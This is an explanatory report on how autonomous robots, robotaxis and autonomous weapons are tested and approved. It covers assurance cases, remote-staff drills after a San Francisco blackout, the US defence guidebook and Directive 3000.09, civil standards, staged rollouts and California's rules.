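Backups also need regular checks in service, because a part that the robot rarely uses can break without anyone noticing. Suppose a backup brake fails on average once every ten years, at a random time. If engineers test it once a year, it will be broken about 5% of the time, while monthly tests reduce that to about 0.4%. These figures hold only if the test would reveal the fault, so a self-check that confirms only that the brake's electronics respond is not enough.

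### Testing the remote staff too

If the fallback relies on people, testing the robot alone covers only part of it. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that operators need backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University said that a company that mishandles a blackout should have to prove it can handle an earthquake. A staffing plan that nobody has tried under load is not enough to provide that backup or proof.

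A company can run most of such a trial without blocking a street. It can send its real staff unannounced requests from several hundred simulated cars while a protected reserve of colleagues serves the real fleet. The testers then raise the rate of requests in steps and record how long answers take and how many simulated cars have been stationary for more than two minutes. The resulting degradation curve for the fleet shows whether delays grow gradually or rise sharply above a certain rate of requests, and how far that rate is from an ordinary day's.

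The simulated emergency should include the other failures likely to come with it. In a blackout or an earthquake, the mobile network may slow down just as requests surge, and tow trucks may get stuck in the same traffic as the cars. Staff based elsewhere have an advantage. An earthquake in California would not hit Waymo's operators in the Philippines, whose use San Francisco officials criticised, although the cars would still need a working network to reach them.

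Some of the staff's answers should be deliberately wrong, such as a path through a simulated cyclist or a closed road, so that testers can count how often the car accepts them. Testers should also do this when staff are overloaded, since people under pressure are likely to make more mistakes. Waymo says its cars refuse unsafe suggestions and that it validates this in every software release. Senator Markey's office found that every company it asked made a similar claim, but said that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on the claim.

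The trial also has to include emergency workers and managers. Dispatchers should call the hotline during the surge, and the testers can compare the waiting times with the 30-second limit that a California law set from July 2026. Managers should have to decide when to pause the service, using only the information they would really have. On 20 December the company paused its service about two hours after stating that it was still operating. The testers could usefully measure the time from the first abnormal rise in requests to the order to pull over, and from that order to the last car leaving the road.

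A few real cars must still take part, on a closed course with the traffic signals out and a poor connection, because simulated cars may find parking spaces that real ones can't. At least one run should have no remote staff at all, to test whether the safety of the streets depends on how many people are on duty. It does if the cars wait in the junction. If every car instead gets out of the way by itself and stays somewhere harmless until people can collect it, a staff shortage only means fewer rides.

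## How can the evidence be combined into a decision to deploy?

Whoever decides whether to deploy a robot has to weigh results from simulations, laboratory trials and field exercises, which differ in quality and test different things. An assurance case organises this evidence into a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for each claim.

### An assurance case for a tunnel robot

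Suppose a fire service wants to send a tracked robot into road tunnels to look for people after a vehicle fire. The top claim has to name the use precisely: the robot is acceptably safe to search tunnels up to one kilometre long, in smoke up to a density of 60 on a scale of 0 to 100, before firefighters enter. The service also has to define "acceptably". It might allow the robot to cause harm, for example by running over a casualty or blocking the way out, on at most one mission in 100, because the alternative is to send people in blind.

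Three sub-claims support the top claim.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance falls gradually up to density 60 and harm stays rare | Degradation and harm curves from simulation, with physical trials at several densities | A steep drop when smoke combines with heat or a wet floor |
| The robot recognises in time that it can no longer search safely | Silent monitoring of successful and failed runs, including disturbances hidden from the developers | Soot that the monitor mistakes for a normal view |
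| It then returns to the entrance or stops somewhere harmless | Faults injected in smoke at different points in the tunnel, with observation after the robot stops | A fallback that needs the sensor that has failed |

The case also has to explain why each piece of evidence supports its claim. For instance, fifty-nine successful returns in clear air are weak evidence that the robot can return through smoke. A reviewer can challenge that inference when the case states it, which is much harder to do with a stack of test reports.

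Suppose that all the physical trials used theatrical fog, which is made of fine droplets and leaves the sensors fairly clean. Smoke from a burning lorry is hot and full of soot. If soot coats the laser scanner's window, performance may collapse well below density 60. The monitor, which engineers tuned in fog, may fail to detect the problem, and the robot may be unable to find its way back because it uses the same scanner to follow the tunnel wall. The false assumption that fog affects the robot as real smoke does would defeat all three sub-claims at once.

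Some invented numbers show how much this matters. In fog, the robot gets out of its depth on one mission in ten. The monitor misses 5% of these cases, and the fallback fails in 5% of the rest. If every such failure causes harm, the rate is just under 1% of missions, which meets the limit. But the engineers also think there is a 5% chance that the assumption about fog is wrong, in which case they would expect harm on half of all missions. The overall risk is then

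0.95 × 0.98% + 0.05 × 50% ≈ 3.4%.

Nearly three-quarters of that risk comes from the assumption. More trials in fog would not reduce that part, but a few trials with real fires in a training tunnel might. The engineers could also redesign the fallback so that the robot follows a cable back to the entrance, which would mean at least one sub-claim no longer depended on the scanner. The 5% is a judgement that other engineers could reasonably dispute, but writing it down helps them decide what to test next.

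The way engineers score hazards can also distort a case. In failure mode and effects analysis, a common method, they rate each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three ratings. Kolhar (2026), in *We know how to build smarter robots*, points out that a catastrophic failure rated 10 for severity and 1 for the other two gets the same score as a failure rated 10 for difficulty of detection and 1 for the other two. Kolhar, a test engineer at the humanoid maker Figure AI, recommends methods that keep more of the context. For the tunnel robot, such methods would stop a rare crushing injury from ranking equal to a trivial fault that is hard to spot.

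The people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved, so the case can become advocacy. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although the type had recently been through a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the case had missed the danger, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway. A reviewer assigned to look for the assumption that would defeat the case partly protects against such advocacy.

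### The US defence guidebook

The Department of Defense recommends assurance cases in its September 2025 guidebook. The guidebook describes a process in which testers break the mission and the system into parts, test them repeatedly during development, and use the combined results to judge whether the system deserves trust.

Military programmes have traditionally tested in separate stages: early research, the contractor's tests, the government's developmental tests, operational tests by military users, and follow-up after acceptance. The guidebook recommends that these stages overlap and share evidence, an approach it calls testing as a continuum. Test specialists should join when a programme writes its requirements, because engineers have to design an autonomous system to be testable. If nobody asks for a log of the monitor's alarms at that point, the testers may be unable to find out later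 why the tunnel robot kept going.

Early involvement also addresses the more basic problem that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, inconsistent or untestable, as the guidebook warns. For example, a tester can't show that a robot fails the requirement "operates safely in smoke" without knowing how much smoke is meant and what counts as safe.

Task-based certification approves a system for particular tasks instead of for everything at once. The tunnel robot might first earn approval to map an empty tunnel, then to search for casualties, and later to work alongside firefighters. This keeps each claim small enough to test. However, approval for two separate tasks doesn't show that the robot can do both together. Approval for a task in light smoke also doesn't extend to thick smoke, so each certificate has to state the conditions as well as the task.

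Testing continues after the military accepts the system, because its software, missions and surroundings all change. An assurance case makes this easier if every piece of evidence is labelled with the software version tested. When engineers replace the monitor, they can then see which claims no longer have valid evidence. A robot that keeps learning in service is harder to test because it has no fixed version. Kolhar argues that engineers need to specify mathematically what the learning process in such robots must never change, and verify those limits as well as test current behaviour.

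The guidebook is non-binding advice for test teams. It also notes that autonomy moves responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. The people who produce the evidence therefore bear more of the blame if the robot fails, which gives them a good reason to insist on being heard before the decision to deploy.

### Testing autonomous weapons in realistic conditions

Testing is compulsory for autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, classes a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has activated it, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from a person. The directive excludes unarmed robots, but the guidebook recommends its principles as good practice for all autonomous systems.

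The directive requires tests to provide sufficient confidence that a weapon works as expected in realistic operational environments, against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. Testers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". The weapon must complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the engagement or get further input from the operator.

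The directive lists jamming, decoys, lost communications and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of failure. It requires programmes to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, but defines this as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still achieves its mission. It gives no figure for an acceptable level, but makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

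Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. Before the second approval, they must verify that the programme has a way to detect changes in the environment, the data or the weapon's use that could contribute to failures. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms or intended operating environment differ substantially from what the officials approved. This sensibly guards against relying on old evidence in new conditions, although deciding which differences are substantial takes a lot of judgement.

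The senior reviews don't apply to semi-autonomous weapons, whose targets an operator selects, or to certain defensive weapons that an operator supervises, such as those that protect a crewed ship or base from incoming attacks. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews for urgent military need. Such a need may well arise because the military faces conditions it did not prepare for, so a waiver could remove scrutiny just when the existing test results are least relevant.

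Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The directive's definitions don't make clear whether the swarm may then search for the individual tanks. Perfect results on a target-recognition test could still leave this open, because the weapon has to detect that the commander's decision no longer fits the situation.

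President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordering a rewrite of the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) allows 90 days for the update, which put the deadline in early September, and requires a review every year after that. Just Security described the update as pending before that deadline. The requirements above come from the January 2023 version, so a programme that relies on them should confirm that they still apply.

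The White House memorandum's definition of robustness could make testing harder. The 2023 directive requires testers to verify that AI is robust "according to design requirements". The memorandum defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance in a variety of circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". If the new directive adopts this definition, meeting the design requirements will no longer be enough. Testers would have to decide how far outside the intended conditions to test, and the definition doesn't specify what level of performance the system must maintain.

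Congress may write some of the requirements into law. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (2026), a defence bill would make the Department report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. Outsiders could then compare what happened in service with the predictions from testing.

### Civil rules for cars and machines

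Civil regulators have no single equivalent of Directive 3000.09. UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for autonomous vehicles from the American standards organisation UL. A company that follows it must produce a safety case, another name for an assurance case, but the standard sets no driving test that every vehicle must pass. Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who commented on the San Francisco blackout, led its drafting. The United Nations forum on vehicle rules has been preparing a regulation for automated driving systems that combines a safety case, an audit of the company's safety management, physical tests and in-service reporting. The EU Machinery Regulation covers machines such as factory and warehouse robots, but not ordinary road vehicles.

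| Rule | Status | Conditions outside the design domain | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Voluntary; first edition in 2020 | The safety case has to cover how the vehicle detects that it is leaving its domain and what it does then | The company and an independent assessor |
| UN regulation on automated driving systems | A working party approved the draft in January 2026 for a vote by the full forum in June | The system has to recognise the limits of its domain, then hand over to a person or reach a minimal risk condition | National approval authorities, or the manufacturer in countries that use self-certification, such as the US |
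| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | An autonomous mobile machine has to alert its supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations that need intervention | The manufacturer for most machines; an outside body for some safety functions that use machine learning |

New UN vehicle regulations usually enter into force at least six months after the forum votes for them, so this one could bind manufacturers in early 2027 at the earliest.

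All three rules depend on the robot's ability to recognise that it has left familiar conditions, which is one of the hardest abilities to test. Understandably, none of them sets a minimum success rate for conditions outside the domain, since nobody can list those conditions. But without one, two competent assessors could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

The EU rule also assumes that a supervisor can receive the alert and respond, which is reasonable in a warehouse with good Wi-Fi but less so for a robot deep in a tunnel. The rule requires an outside check for safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour", but it is debatable whether that includes a policy that engineers train once and then freeze.

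Some robots reach buyers with much less scrutiny. Kolhar wrote in June 2026 that anyone could buy a humanoid for $14,000 with no reviewed safety certification or standard test protocol. He proposes that engineers who test these machines give standards bodies more feedback. That would help, but committees that rely on industry engineers also need members who don't profit from an early launch.

### Widening the conditions in steps

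A company can also start with a narrow operational design domain and widen it as evidence accumulates. The tunnel robot might begin in short, empty tunnels with light smoke and a rescue team at the entrance. The fire service could then allow thicker smoke, longer tunnels and eventually tunnels with people inside, preferably one change at a time. Before each step, the engineers update the assurance case and explain why results from the last step support the next one.

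Deploying robots in stages limits the damage a hidden weakness can do. Suppose an unsuspected condition causes a serious failure on one mission in 200, each robot does one mission a day, and it takes a week to understand the first failure and stop the fleet. On average, that failure will come on about the 200th mission, whatever the fleet's size. In the week that follows, a fleet of 20 would complete 140 more missions, with an expected 0.7 further failures, while a fleet of 1,000 would complete 7,000, with an expected 35.

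The organisation should decide in advance what will make it stop, because after an incident somebody can nearly always find a reason to call it exceptional. Any serious injury might halt the programme at once. For less serious events, the organisation can pause after a set number, for example if the robot's alarm comes too late on two of the first 50 missions. If the true rate of late alarms is 10%, this rule has about a 97% chance of stopping the robot. If the rate is 1%, the chance of an unnecessary stop is about 9%. But at 3% the robot has a better than even chance of continuing, so a fire service that considers 3% unacceptable needs more missions or a stricter rule.

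Each incident should become a test for the next version. Engineers can recreate it in simulation and vary the details, since a robot that passes an exact replay may still fail in a slightly different scene. Waymo updated its software after the San Antonio flood, for example, but another of its cars still drove into floodwater in Atlanta.

Small early stages can't reveal problems that arise only at scale. For example, 20 cars could never have overwhelmed 20 remote employees, no matter how many dark junctions the cars met. Waymo told the Cyprus Mail that it had established its cars' confirmation checks during early deployment and was now refining them to match its current scale. A larger fleet is therefore a new condition that needs its own evidence, even if every car stays on the same streets.

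Staging also exposes people to risks that testing has not ruled out. Firefighters who volunteer for a trial can weigh those risks against the benefits. A patient in an ambulance stuck behind a stalled robotaxi has no such choice, yet bears part of the harm while the company learns from the failure. A slow rollout puts fewer people in that position, but whether the remaining risk is fair to them is a political question that can't be settled with test data.

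### How much proof should come first?

Koopman said in the Cyprus Mail that regulators would be "derelict" if, after a mishandled blackout, they didn't require robotaxi companies to prove they can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could cut power, as a blackout does, while also damaging roads and flooding the emergency services with calls. A company whose cars blocked streets in a blackout therefore can't expect people to believe without evidence that its cars could handle an earthquake.

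Nobody can stage an earthquake in San Francisco, so a company can't prove with certainty that its cars would degrade gracefully in one. It can present an assurance case that includes results from a staff drill with simulated cars. Such a drill would cost little compared with running a fleet, so it would be hard for a company to object to this requirement. A company could still pass the drill and then fail in a real earthquake because of something the drill left out.

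Developers respond by citing their operating records. Waymo stressed how many dark junctions its cars had crossed during the blackout, and it has published studies that report fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have. If that advantage is real, keeping the cars off the road until they have passed every imaginable test also allows injuries that they would have prevented. Developers are right, too, that deployment reveals problems that no earlier test would have found.

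The blackout is a poor example of such a problem, though, because simple arithmetic could have predicted the queue for remote staff. The argument from experience justifies some deployment before every surprise is known, but not skipping a test for a danger so easy to foresee. Good crash statistics from ordinary days also don't show what a fleet will do in unusual conditions.

The Pentagon is also giving more weight to how systems perform in use. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* (2026) quotes an October letter from two leaders of the Project Agincourt programme: "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut." Judging systems this way should expose weaknesses that a paper review would miss. But commanders will tend to choose missions they expect a system to handle, and a drone that disappears in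 combat may leave no record of why. The results will be easier to interpret if the military also records the missions for which commanders rejected a system.

Others would allow autonomous robots only where a human can take over. In a related argument, the robotics professor Missy Cummings told the Cyprus Mail that remote staff are there for when the system doesn't respond as it should, and that the federal government should regulate their work. Such a limit is practical for some machines. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final decision to attack.

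Human control helps only if the operator has a working connection, is free to respond and has enough time. During the blackout, too few operators were free. In a tunnel the radio may fail, and a remote employee has no time to understand the scene when a car is two seconds from a collision. Applying the limit strictly would also keep robots out of many of the places where people most want them. It is a good rule for an early stage, or for a robot that can wait safely until someone answers.

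The best compromise is probably to demand different evidence for different dangers. If a danger is foreseeable and could disable a whole fleet at once, as an earthquake could, the company should have to run a drill for it before expanding. Staged service with firm stopping rules is more defensible for dangers that nobody can yet identify. Koopman and Cummings both suggest extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size, which would require proof when the fleet becomes large enough for a shared failure to threaten a city.

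### What California has done since the blackout

In California, the state decides whether robotaxis may operate. San Francisco can hold hearings, publish counts of stalled cars and press for changes, as it did after the blackout, but it can't withdraw a company's permit. The two state agencies that issue permits, the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission, said in December 2025 that they were looking into the incident. According to the Cyprus Mail, the Department of Motor Vehicles was also discussing emergency response with Waymo and other companies and drafting standards for remote drivers.

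California passed some of the current rules in 2024 as Assembly Bill 1777, and the bill's main requirements took effect in July 2026. Police can issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Emergency officials can order a company to keep its fleet out of an area, and the company must begin to comply within two minutes. The 30-second limit for answering calls from emergency workers took effect the same month.

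These rules should help an ambulance crew that finds a robotaxi in its way. They work less well if officials are overwhelmed or the network is down, because someone has to send the order and the cars have to receive it. The state's freeway ban of November 2026 went further by narrowing the operational design domain of Waymo's cars. None of these measures requires a company to show, before it adds more cars, that its fleet could clear the streets after an earthquake.
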